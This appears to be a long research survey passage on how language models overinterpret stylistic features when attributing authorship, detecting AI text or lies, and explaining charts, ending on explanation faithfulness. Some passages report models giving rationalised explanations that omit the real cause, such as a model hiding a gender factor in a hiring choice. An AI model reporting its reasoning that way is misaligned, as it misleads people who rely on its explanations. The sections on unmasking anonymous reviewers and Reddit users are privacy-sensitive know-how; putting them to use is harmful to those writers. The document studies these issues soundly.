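No one appears to have repeated the experiment in Latin or any other historical language by December 2026. In *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models for Authorship Attribution*, Schmidt, Vybornaya and Yamshchikov trained models to attribute an ancient Greek treatise on rhetoric, so they did not test what a general-purpose model concludes from the features it names. *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages?* (2025) includes a zero-shot attribution test on 175 Greek books by 17 authors, including Plato and Aeschylus. GPT and Llama models did best on Plato and one other author, and GPT identified none of the books by five others. According to the paper, some of the high scores suggest that the models had seen those works in training. This would complicate any repeat of the sermon test, because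 a model that recognises a passage can name its author without considering its style.

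## In what other tasks do models notice the right features and conclude wrongly?

The Latin study gave two examples of the error but did not count how often it happened. The closest thing to a count comes from AI-text detection, the task of judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for a verdict and an explanation, then checked the two separately. Models make similar mistakes when they judge whether someone is lying, predict the grammar of a language, explain misleading charts or interpret literature.

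### Was it a person or a machine?

Ji and colleagues took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and wrote 1,000 prompts to match their themes, structure and style. Six models answered every prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2. The same six then acted as detectors. The detection prompt asked for an answer first and then a detailed explanation.

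Three of the paper's authors, all undergraduate computer science students, checked the explanations for 100 texts from each of the seven sets, one written by humans and six by machines. They marked an explanation as accurate if it was logical, relevant to the text and picked out features that distinguish human from machine writing. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so they applied the same standard, though that standard could still be wrong.

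GPT-4o was the best detector, but its F1 score averaged only 65 out of 100. Ji and colleagues published a breakdown for three of the detectors, each of which judged 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts.

| Detector | Right verdicts | Of these, explanation false | Wrong verdicts | Of these, explanation accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 142 | 50 (35%) | 58 | 10 (17%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 116 | 44 (38%) | 84 | 17 (20%) |
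| Qwen2 72B | 129 | 43 (33%) | 71 | 14 (20%) |

When GPT-4o classified a text correctly, the annotators rejected its explanation more often for human texts (37 of 78) than for machine texts (13 of 64). The other two detectors did not show this pattern.

The paper's caption labels these counts as results from a later test in which models could also answer "undecided". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the surrounding text discusses the two-way test and the counts have no category for undecided answers. F1 scores recalculated from the counts are about 71, 58 and 64 for the three detectors. These are closer to the paper's scores for the two-way test on texts written by GPT-4o (73, 58 and 64) than to its scores for the three-way test (80, 62 and 72).

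An accurate explanation can accompany a wrong verdict for two reasons. A person may have written a text that has several features more common in machine writing. Or the model may give the opposite answer to the one its explanation supports. The counts don't distinguish between these two cases.

### What counts as an inaccurate feature?

Ji and colleagues sorted the false explanations into inaccurate features, hallucinations and incorrect reasoning. When the verdict was right, inaccurate features made up 89% to 96% of the false explanations, depending on the detector, and incorrect reasoning made up only 2% to 5%. When the verdict was wrong, inaccurate features made up 81% to 90%, and hallucinations made up the rest.

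These figures seem to contradict the Latin study, because they suggest that models usually pick the wrong features and seldom reason badly from the right ones. But several of the paper's own examples of inaccurate features are cases of overinterpretation:

- **Jargon:** A model attributed a human-written passage on quantum entanglement to a machine because it was full of scientific terms. The terms are there. Ji and colleagues object that human experts also write about advanced topics, which amounts to saying that the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
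- **Grammar mistakes:** A model read a review that began "The book were interesting" and took the errors as a sign of AI. The errors are real, but Ji and colleagues point out that people are more likely to make them. The model therefore counted evidence for a human author as evidence against one.
- **Emotional nuance:** A model attributed a passage about a man who speaks of hope with evident sadness to a human, on the grounds that such depth is "often unique to human expression". The contrast is in the text, but language models can write such passages too.

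The annotators' instructions treat weighing errors the same way. In a worked example, a model attributes a text to a machine because of its "highly structured argumentation" and impersonal tone. The instructions classify this explanation as inaccurate because people can write like that too, not because the text lacks either feature.

The other two groups are no clearer. The example of incorrect reasoning concerns a formal passage about economic policy. The model wrote that formality suggests a human expert but that language models can imitate it, and concluded that a language model wrote the passage. If people and machines both write formally, the tone isn't evidence for either, so this is much the same mistake as the one about jargon. One example of a hallucination is also debatable. The model wrote that a passage kept repeating "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". The two-sentence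 passage contains the first phrase twice and the second once, so the model exaggerated a repetition that was partly there.

The share of false explanations that involve overinterpretation depends on the definition. Counting only what Ji and colleagues call incorrect reasoning gives 2% to 5% when the verdict is right. Adding every inaccurate feature would give more than 90%, but that is too high because the group also includes vague and misidentified features. A proper count would need to check whether each feature is in the text and how much more common it is in machine writing than in human writing. Annotators can check whether a feature is present by reading the text, but comparing how common it is requires measurements from large collections, and three students' impressions are a poor substitute.

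### Allowing the answer "undecided"

Ji and colleagues repeated the test with "undecided" as a third option, for texts that could plausibly come from either source. They report that detection improved by 5.6% on average and that the proportion of faulty explanations fell by 13.3%. GPT-4o's F1 score on its own texts rose from 73 to 80 for verdicts and from 67 to 72 for explanations. Smaller models improved less consistently.

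The two tests used different answer keys, however. In the two-way test, the right answer was whoever had written the text. In the three-way test, annotators who knew the origin of each text voted on whether it should keep its true label or become "undecided". A detector could now score a point for declining to judge a text on which it previously had to guess, which may explain some of the improvement. It would have been fairer to rescore the two-way verdicts on only the texts that the annotators considered decidable.

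Even so, "undecided" is the right answer when the evidence doesn't favor either answer. In one example from the annotators' instructions, labeled as an accurate explanation, a model reads a passage on quantum mechanics, notes its factual content and neutral tone, and answers that it can't tell who wrote it. The explanation labeled as inaccurate also mentioned an impersonal tone, so the labels differed because of the conclusion the model drew from that tone.

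### Signs of lying

In studies of lie detection, researchers know which statements are false, so they can estimate how well a feature indicates lying. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on courtroom testimony, people's true and false descriptions of acquaintances, and hotel reviews, half of which paid writers had made up. In one part of the study, the models gave a verdict and then justified it. Miah and colleagues searched the justifications for cues such as vagueness and detail, and checked how often the verdicts were right when those cues appeared.

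Llama took vagueness as a sign of lying. It cited vagueness in 16 descriptions of acquaintances and judged all 16 deceptive, but 11 were truthful. One truthful speaker said that friends had stopped seeing someone "just because the, that whole reason", without saying what the reason was. The remark is vague, but conversation often is. Llama drew the same inference 14 times in courtroom testimony and was right 11 times. The numbers are small, and the courtroom labels assume that guilty verdicts identify liars, but the results suggest that a cue can be informative in one setting and misleading in another.

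Miah and colleagues examined a random sample of 86 hotel reviews for which Llama had mentioned specific detail. Llama called every review that lacked detail fake and every detailed one genuine.

| | Actually fake | Actually genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked detail, so Llama answered "deceptive" | 54 | 13 |
| Had detail, so Llama answered "truthful" | 7 | 12 |

In this sample, 89% of the fake reviews lacked detail, and so did 52% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of a fake. If half of the reviews were fake, one that lacked detail would have a 63% probability of being fake. Llama treated a real but modest clue as conclusive. The clue may be weaker still, because Llama correctly classified 77% of the reviews in the sample but only 65% of all 1,091 reviews for which it cited detail.

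*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) measured linguistic properties such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and emotional words in seven collections of true and deceptive texts. In three of the collections, people wrote persuasive arguments, and a text counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim. None of the properties correlated significantly with deception in those three, in either English or German. Some correlated significantly in the other four, but none more strongly than about 0.3, and the direction of a few correlations differed between collections. For example, true statements of opinion scored higher than false ones on a standard measure of how authentic a text sounds, but false accounts of people's plans scored higher than true ones.

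When the small model Mistral-7B mistook deceptive texts for truthful ones, the reasons it gave most often included an honest tone, emotional expression and coherence. The study analysed only the explanations for wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the model gave the same reasons for correct ones.

The prompt also affected what the models concluded from the same texts. With a simple prompt, the small models leaned towards "truthful". When prompted to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive", and their overall performance did not consistently improve. Larger models leaned towards "truthful" with every prompt.

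### Signs of depression

Clinicians drew a similar distinction between noticing evidence and weighing it when they reviewed the system in *DepressionAgent* (2026), which assesses depression risk from a person's words, voice and appearance. Sometimes the system misread the evidence, mistaking background song lyrics for the participant's speech, or a description of someone else's depression for the participant's own. At other times the behaviour was real, but the system treated it as a stronger sign of risk than it was, even though it had other possible explanations. The overinterpreted signs came from sound and video, so this error resembles the linguistic one but is not an instance of it.

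The clinicians listed "inappropriate evidence weighting" as a separate, less frequent problem, but reading too much into an ambiguous behaviour is also a weighing error. As with AI-text detection, how common these errors appear depends on which categories one adds together.

### Guessing a language's grammar from its neighbours

In the tasks so far, a model had to find evidence in a text. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) supplied the evidence in the prompt, which makes it easier to check how a model used it. They asked models whether a language has a particular property, such as consonants made with both lips. The prompt listed some of the language's known properties, along with information about five related languages and five spoken nearby.

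Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 score of 91 with all this evidence, but only 47 when given little more than the language's name, family and region. In about a tenth of the questions, the evidence conflicted, with most of the related languages pointing to one answer and most of the nearby languages to the other. Llama scored 89 on these questions, while following the majority within any one kind of evidence scored between 46 and 54. Models can therefore weigh evidence well in some tasks.

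Llama's written reasons were less reliable than its answers. Five undergraduates answered 180 of the questions from the same evidence, then judged whether Llama's explanations contradicted that evidence. On average they found contradictions in 20.9% of the explanations, though they often disagreed about which ones (kappa 0.415). A majority objected to 30 explanations, but Llama's answer was still right in 26 of those cases. In the other four, its whole explanation was "Insufficient direct evidence".

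The clearest error in weighing evidence concerns Garo, a language of north-east India and Bangladesh. The question was whether Garo has implosives, which are consonants made by drawing air inwards. Four of the five related languages, four of the five nearby ones and both clues from Garo's own properties pointed to "no". Llama answered "yes", reasoning that the closest languages with implosives were closer than the closest without them. The difference was slight among related languages, and the claim was false for nearby ones, since the nearest language without implosives was 121 kilometres away and the nearest with them was 473.

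Llama may have taken this argument from the prompt, which included advice that a few close neighbours might outweigh a larger group. The prompt also included a sample explanation in which the majority supported one answer and the closest relatives supported the other. Llama's explanation for Garo has almost the same wording, and none of the five annotators flagged it.

An explanation can also mislead by omitting evidence. For the Polynesian language Anuta, Llama correctly predicted that a property was absent and cited the closest relative that lacked it. The explanation omitted that the nearest neighbour with the property was closer than the nearest one without it.

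### One explanation for every misleading chart

A feature that nearly every example shares can't explain what is wrong with a particular one. This problem was common in *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026), which tested 16 models on 2,336 tweets containing charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The models rated how much each of five persuasive techniques contributed to misleading the reader. The techniques were "information access" (which data to include or leave out), "mapping" (how a chart turns numbers into positions, sizes and colours), wording, signals of trustworthiness and interactive design.

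For comparison, 11 visualization experts each rated 12 charts, one for each type of error in the analysis, after learning what the error was. They attributed design errors mainly to mapping, which received 52% of the total rating for badly chosen visual encodings. For reasoning errors such as cherry-picking, they gave more weight to the choice of data and to wording.

When the prompt didn't name the specific error, most of the models attributed all 12 types of error to the choice of data. DeepSeek-VL2 gave that explanation between 57% and 74% of the total rating, and between 55% and 73% when the prompt did name the error. Every chart leaves something out, so the observation is nearly always true, just as two sermons will nearly always both quote Scripture. But the choice of data doesn't explain why a shortened axis makes a small change look large.

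Most models did better when they were told what the error was. Their ratings then varied about twice as much from one type of error to another, though many models' ratings still varied less than the experts'. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick did best. They had not relied on a single technique before they were told the error, and afterward they distinguished design errors from reasoning errors most clearly.

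The models were much worse at recognising which charts were misleading. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score for this task, flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading. Flagging every chart would have given 50%. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all charts. The explanations for sound and misleading charts were also similar in meaning, which suggests the models could find something to criticise in almost any chart.

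The bias towards data selection may be partly due to the tweets. In a second test, on 130 misleading charts from a gallery kept by visualization specialists, the models cited mapping most often. Blasilli and Angelini expected this because the gallery contains many distorted axes and areas. But if the models cited data selection regardless of the error, changing the charts should have made little difference. Perhaps the argumentative captions on the pandemic tweets drew the models' attention to what the tweets left out.

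### Choosing one reading of an ambiguous sentence

In literary interpretation, a failure to notice something can easily be mistaken for a failure to weigh it. For *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), 11 specialists in linguistics, philosophy and literature wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and human experts marked the responses of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 72% of the available marks.

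GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the 40 literary questions, and on average gave them 84% for relevance, 37% for accuracy and 28% for covering the points in the ideal answer. These averages include two models that had not been trained to follow instructions and could answer almost nothing. Low coverage mostly reflects omissions, so it is weak evidence of overinterpretation. For instance, one question presents an argument that moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Models often recognised the form of the argument but overlooked the change of tense that made it invalid.

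Another question produced errors closer to the one in the Latin study. A speaker announces that there is a great deal of backstory to tell, and someone replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and the exchange doesn't show which. DeepSeek R1 answered that the listener did not want to hear the backstory. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the reply as friendly encouragement. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it, so it noticed the ambiguity and still drew too firm a conclusion. The human markers gave the 17 models a total of 4 points out of a possible 34. Sol gave higher scores to the answers to reworded versions, awarding 44% of the marks.

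### How researchers know that a conclusion is wrong

In most of these cases, a model cites a real feature that is also common when its conclusion is false. People use jargon too, honest speakers are vague, and sound charts leave data out. Researchers can be more certain in some cases than in others that the model gave the evidence too much weight. They can estimate a rough likelihood ratio for the hotel reviews because the reviews' authorship is known. The Garo case is also fairly secure, since the database records the right answer and the prompt contained all the evidence that Llama cited. For AI-text detection and charts, the assessment of an explanation depends on students or experts. For the literary questions, it depends on an ideal answer, which other specialists might dispute.

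Sometimes the label used to judge a prediction is itself open to doubt. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a model that predicts depression from people's written accounts of their lives. Its developers compared its predictions with the writers' own scores on a standard questionnaire, then gave two psychiatrists 16 cases where the model's confident prediction disagreed with the score. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model's prediction in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. They knew what the model had predicted, which may have influenced them. But if they were right, most of these apparent errors were sound readings of the text.

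## Do the newest models still misjudge what features show?

The best models of late 2026 judge authorship far more accurately than the models in the last two sections, but some still give features too much weight. Most of the evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 and required each to state its evidence before answering.

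### A prompt that asks how strong each feature is

The prompt contains one document and two questions, with no examples or tools. The first question is who came up with the ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation. The second is who wrote the words. The answers can differ because a person can have a model rewrite their draft, or write up a model's plot in their own words.

The model must first list every major feature it notices. For each one it gives:

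- the observation, in one sentence
- whether it points to a human or to AI
- its strength (low, medium or high)
- an exact quotation
- the reason it points that way

The model then compares the strong evidence with the weak, names the deciding factor or factors, and explains why they outweigh the rest. Finally, it estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the ideas and how much of the prose came from AI. Desai and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a verdict of "AI".

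One document was a human-written poem about a butterfly whose beauty makes it lonely. Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September 2026, rated the butterfly's wish to be a caterpillar again as medium-strength evidence of a human author, because the idea is unusual and sounds like a personal feeling. It called the premise and the abrupt ending decisive, and estimated AI's share of the ideas at 5%.

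This prompt asks the model to rate how much each observation counts, but unlike the expert list in the Latin study, it names no features. The ratings are rough substitutes for likelihood ratios, and they are useful only if the features a model rates "high" are better evidence than those it rates lower. Desai and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

### How far accuracy has moved

The table gives accuracy in percent on a sample of 860 documents. The four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose count equally, so a model that always answered "human" would score 50.

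| Model | Released | Prose | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 93 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 93 | 87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o did best on the Latin sermons but hardly beat guessing. The scores for ideas are less precise than they look, because a quarter of each score comes from only 50 documents in which people had written up a model's ideas.

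Current models also rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the prose of one to AI, and Opus 5.5 and Sol each attributed about ten. In Ji and colleagues' smaller test, GPT-4o had attributed 22 of 100 human texts to machines. The new collection includes many peer reviews, student essays and academic papers, where people hedge, write formally and use jargon, so a model that treated any of these features as proof of AI would have misclassified thousands of texts.

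The models may have seen some of these texts in training, so Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 812 of them as human. The leading models disagreed with Pangram on 0.5% to 5% of those, and nobody knows for certain which classifications were correct.

Most of the remaining errors involve human texts that a model has edited. Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of these texts. Some of the misses are hard to call misjudgments, because the answer key counts any text edited by a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words.

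The testing company Vals AI had reached a similar result about detection two months earlier, in an evaluation that its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, dates to September 30, 2026. According to Desai and colleagues, the evaluation showed that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors of AI prose. It used private writing samples, which the models were less likely to have seen before.

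### Does listing the evidence help?

Desai and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents, using four increasingly detailed versions of the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy overall and on texts where a person supplied the ideas but a model wrote or rewrote the prose.

| Prompt | Ideas, all texts | Ideas, human ideas in AI prose | Prose, all texts | Prose, human ideas in AI prose |
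|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 85.0 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 73.1 |
| Definitions added | 92.0 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 74.9 |
| Observations and reasoning added | 96.6 | 94.8 | 88.5 | 73.7 |
| Ideas and prose judged together | 97.0 | 96.7 | 89.8 | 77.3 |

When given only the question, Sol wrongly credited AI with the ideas in more than a third of the texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. It apparently treated machine-like wording as evidence that AI had also supplied the ideas. This is overinterpretation because, although the AI wording was really there, people often ask models to reword their drafts. Providing definitions corrected much of the error, and asking for observations before the verdict added another 10.6 points.

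The gain suggests that writing out the evidence can change a model's answer, so not all stated reasoning is added after the answer is fixed. But Sol may have benefited from working through the question in smaller steps rather than from the particular features on the list.

For prose, where features such as hedging and sentence structure matter most, asking Sol to write down its observations made no clear difference to how well it judged the text. It may have considered the same features in its reasoning before it replied, or it may have recognised AI prose in some way that its list doesn't describe.

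None of the four prompts supplied an expert's list of features, so this was not a repeat of the Latin experiment. The tests of such lists described earlier included no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, so they don't show whether a list would help or hurt a model like Opus 5.5.

### What an old date proves

The clearest misjudgment in the new explanations concerns dates, which are part of a text's content rather than its style. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. This reasoning gives the right answer for those texts, but it fails when a model has recently rewritten something a person wrote years ago, because the rewrite usually keeps the dates.

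An old date is fairly good evidence of who had the ideas but very weak evidence of who chose the present wording, because it is about as likely to appear in an old human text as in a model's rewriting of one. When Opus 5.5 took an old date as evidence of human wording in texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

A second experiment suggests that the dates did not mislead Opus 5.5, although they had seemed to. Desai and colleagues took the 190 documents that mention a year, out of the sample of 860, and changed every year to 2026, except in web addresses and online paper identifiers. They ran the same prompt on both versions. They also ran it twice on the unchanged version to see how many verdicts would change by chance.

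| Model | Ideas verdicts changed: new years | Ideas verdicts changed: plain rerun | Prose verdicts changed: new years | Prose verdicts changed: plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

If old dates had been causing "human" verdicts, changing them to 2026 should have turned some of those verdicts into "AI". Only one of Opus 5.5's prose verdicts changed that way, and three changed from "AI" to "human". The method can detect reliance on dates, because it did so in the weaker DeepSeek model. Of that model's 30 changed verdicts on ideas, 29 changed to "AI", and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

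The first result shows that Opus 5.5's stated reasoning gives a date much more weight as evidence about prose than it deserves. The second suggests that the written year seldom decides the verdict. Both could be true if Opus 5.5 misses some AI prose because the rewriting was light and the text still sounds human, and then cites the date as a rationalisation.

However, the two results come from different sets of documents. An accuracy of 35.4% requires at least 48 texts, 31 of them misjudged, but Opus 5.5 got only about 18 prose verdicts wrong in the set of 190. To study the argument, Desai and colleagues needed many texts in which Opus 5.5 made it. For the replacement test, they needed texts containing years, whether or not Opus 5.5 had mentioned them. Opus 5.5 may have made the argument about only a few of the 190 texts, and an effect on so few would be easy to miss.

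The test could also miss an influence from dates because a text about an old election or an outdated phone still seems old after its years are changed, or because a date could change the estimated AI share without moving it across 0.5. A more direct test would change the years only in the texts where Opus 5.5 had made the argument and misjudged the prose.

### The same evidence, but different deciding factors

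Desai and colleagues also compared the explanations Opus 5.5, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave for about 2,850 documents. They used Opus 5.5 to match the points two explanations shared. The table gives the range of agreement across the three pairs of models, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

| What the explanations share | Prose | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| The evidence cited | 0.74–0.81 | 0.85–0.92 |
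| What the shared evidence indicates, and why | 0.84–0.88 | 0.63–0.76 |
| The deciding factors | 0.63–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The models listed largely the same points but agreed less on which were the deciding factors. Their agreement on deciding factors was still better than chance, which would give an average score of 0.33 if two models listed the same six points and each picked two at random. Two people checked a small sample of the matches and accepted most of them, though they saw the proposed matches first, which may have influenced them.

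The models' explanations could name different deciding factors without any of them being unfaithful, since two models could reach the same verdict in different ways. Agreement wouldn't prove the explanations faithful either, because models trained on the same articles about AI style could produce the same commentary regardless of what determines their answers.

The models are right about whether many of the cited features suggest human or AI writing. They treated hedging as a sign of AI prose, openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Studies that compared human and AI texts found the same tendencies. These findings show only that each feature's likelihood ratio is on the correct side of 1. Desai and colleagues caution that their catalogue records which features the models cite, not how reliable those features are.

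### Telling one company's model from another's

GPT-6.1 Sol is among the best models at telling AI prose from human prose, but it badly overinterprets features when asked which AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates.

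Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Some of the features they cited are classical ones. Opus 5.5 and Argon often pointed out polysyndeton and asyndeton in Claude's stories, and they associated hedging with GPT's news articles.

Sol attributed 1,808 of the texts to OpenAI and was right about 13.7% of them. OpenAI's models had written 11.8% of the collection, so picking texts at random would have done nearly as well. Sol attributed 83% of OpenAI's texts to OpenAI, but also about 70% of everyone else's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Its explanations listed supposed GPT traits, but it found them more often in other companies' texts than in GPT's. A feature such as hedging may help distinguish AI prose from human prose but do little to distinguish GPT from its competitors.

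Some wrong answers in this test probably came from detectors that recognised Claude's habits correctly but lacked the information that other models now shared them. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. These two models were also closest to a Claude model when Desai and colleagues compared the frequencies of common words and punctuation marks. According to a US government advisory, Kimi K3's developer trained it on Claude's output.

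### A feature that a model read backwards

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a similar problem with computer code. They had models solve short Python exercises, then asked other models which of two solutions a named model had written. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick Claude Opus 4.6's solution from a pair that also included one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right 7.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could evidently distinguish the two styles, but it usually attributed them to the wrong models.

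The most obvious difference was the docstring, a note inside a function describing what it does. Only 7 of Opus 4.6's 257 solutions had one, so choosing the solution without a docstring as Claude's would have been right 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge, usually chose the one with a docstring. That would have made sense for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that wrote docstrings in 98% of its solutions. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that the judge's choices reflected either a stereotype about Claude or an assumption that the stronger model would write more polished code.

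When models had to pick out their own code, most tended to choose the longer solution. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated strongly with how often the model's own solution was longer (r = 0.93). Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against a DeepSeek model that writes short code, but 31.5% of the time against GPT-5.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed docstrings, comments and notes on data types, gave the variables neutral names and standardised the layout. The code passed the same tests as before, but ten of twelve results moved close to chance. The other two followed a remaining difference in length. This is good evidence that surface features produced the answers, though it doesn't separate the features' individual effects. A simple trained classifier could still pick out GPT-5's cleaned-up code 93% to 96% of the time, so the code contained evidence that the judges weren't using.

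The judges gave one-word answers, so the study can't show whether their explanations would have mentioned length or docstrings. Most of the judges were small, fast or older models, and the newest models might do better.

### Recognising a particular writer

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the person who wrote a text, again without giving them a list of candidates. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had ethics approval to study the reviews.

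A model's success depended heavily on its familiarity with the writer. In separate queries that gave only a name, the models rated their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5's ratings of Reddit users were also a better predictor of which users it would identify than their recent activity was.

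The explanations, by contrast, are about the text. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, it cited sentence fragments without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It named the combination of syntax and subject matter as decisive.

In a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 tended to be right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and wrong when it discussed the review's layout, standard wording or rating fields (r = −0.36). Every reviewer filled in the same form, so its layout can't distinguish one reviewer from another. But the layout probably didn't cause the errors. Fable 5.2 may have described it because it found no better evidence.

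On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was rarely both confident and wrong, as it often would have been if it had treated such weak evidence as decisive. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far worse, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

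### Does familiarity make the cited features irrelevant?

A model may recognise a familiar writer much as people recognise a face, and then look for features to justify the name. For the Reddit users it knew best, Fable 5.2 identified 88% of comments at the lowest reasoning setting and 89% at the highest, so it didn't seem to need to weigh the evidence at length. When it didn't know the writer, it gave the same name in all five runs for only a third of the comments. The prompt required supporting observations in every run, so Fable 5.2 must have cited features of the same comment as evidence for different people.

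The other possibility is that the model does rely on the features but needs to be familiar with an author's writing to weigh them. To weigh sentences that begin with "For", for example, it must know how often Oates and other novelists write them. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 knew only a little, a higher reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. The extra reasoning may have helped it compare the text with what it remembered, or it may just have helped it recall the name.

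An imitation test suggests that models store something about how people write. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, then tried to identify the user from each imitation. It named the user from at least one imitation for 45% of those it knew well and had identified from their real comments, compared with 4% of those it claimed to know but had failed to identify. However, the model could have stored users' favourite topics as much as their habits of style.

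Knowing a paper's subject isn't always enough to identify its reviewer. Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 2% of a set of published reviews when given only the paper's title and abstract, and for 28% when given the review itself.

Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on recent research papers. Wording therefore seems to matter a lot for recognising reviewers, while a paper's content may reveal its authors. The test can't show whether the features named in an explanation led the model to its answer, because each rewrite changed many features at once and may have dropped some identifying details.

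## Did the cited feature produce the prediction?

GPT-4o's explanation of its wrong answer about Leander either faithfully described bad reasoning or rationalised an answer that something else, such as subject matter, had produced. The remedy depends on which it was. Telling the model how much a preacher's use of exclamations varies should change the answer if the exclamations drove it, but if subject matter did, the model may just stop mentioning exclamations and answer as before.

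### Why reading the explanation doesn't settle it

A model could give the same explanation, word for word, whether or not the cited feature produced its prediction. Any two 500-word passages differ in dozens of ways, so a model that based its answer on something else could still cite real differences between them. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but the model may also select features that fit an answer it was already likely to give, so the order of the text doesn't help much in telling the two apart.

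A correct answer doesn't prove that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. Suppose one preacher wrote about fasting and another about the Trinity. A model that judged only by subject would correctly answer "different authors", and could add accurate remarks about sentence length even though sentence length played no part in its answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a model's explanations look reasonable but omit a factor that affected its choice. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and traits in 85% of runs, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman,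 70% of the time, up from 26%, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

### Changing the feature

The nurse example is an intervention test. The researcher runs the model many times on each version of the text and compares how often it gives each answer. A simple measure of the change is the total variation distance, which Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use:

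effect of a feature = ½ × sum over all answers of |P(answer, edited text) − P(answer, original text)|

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model no longer gives any of its old answers. When there are only two answers, the effect is the change in the share of either one, so swapping the nurses' genders had an effect of 0.44.

Matton and colleagues use a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and average it over the alternative values that a feature could take:

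effect = average over edits of the sum over all answers of P(answer, edited) × log[P(answer, edited) ÷ P(answer, original)]

This version gives extra weight to edits that make a previously rare answer common.

In an invented example, a model reads two sermons by the same preacher and wrongly concludes that different people wrote them. Its explanation cites rhetorical questions, which appear in only one sermon, but the sermons also differ in subject. A researcher makes four versions of the pair and runs the model 100 times on each. The table shows how often the model answers "different authors".

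| | Subjects as written | Subjects matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical questions as written | 90% | 40% |
| Questions rewritten as statements | 85% | 35% |

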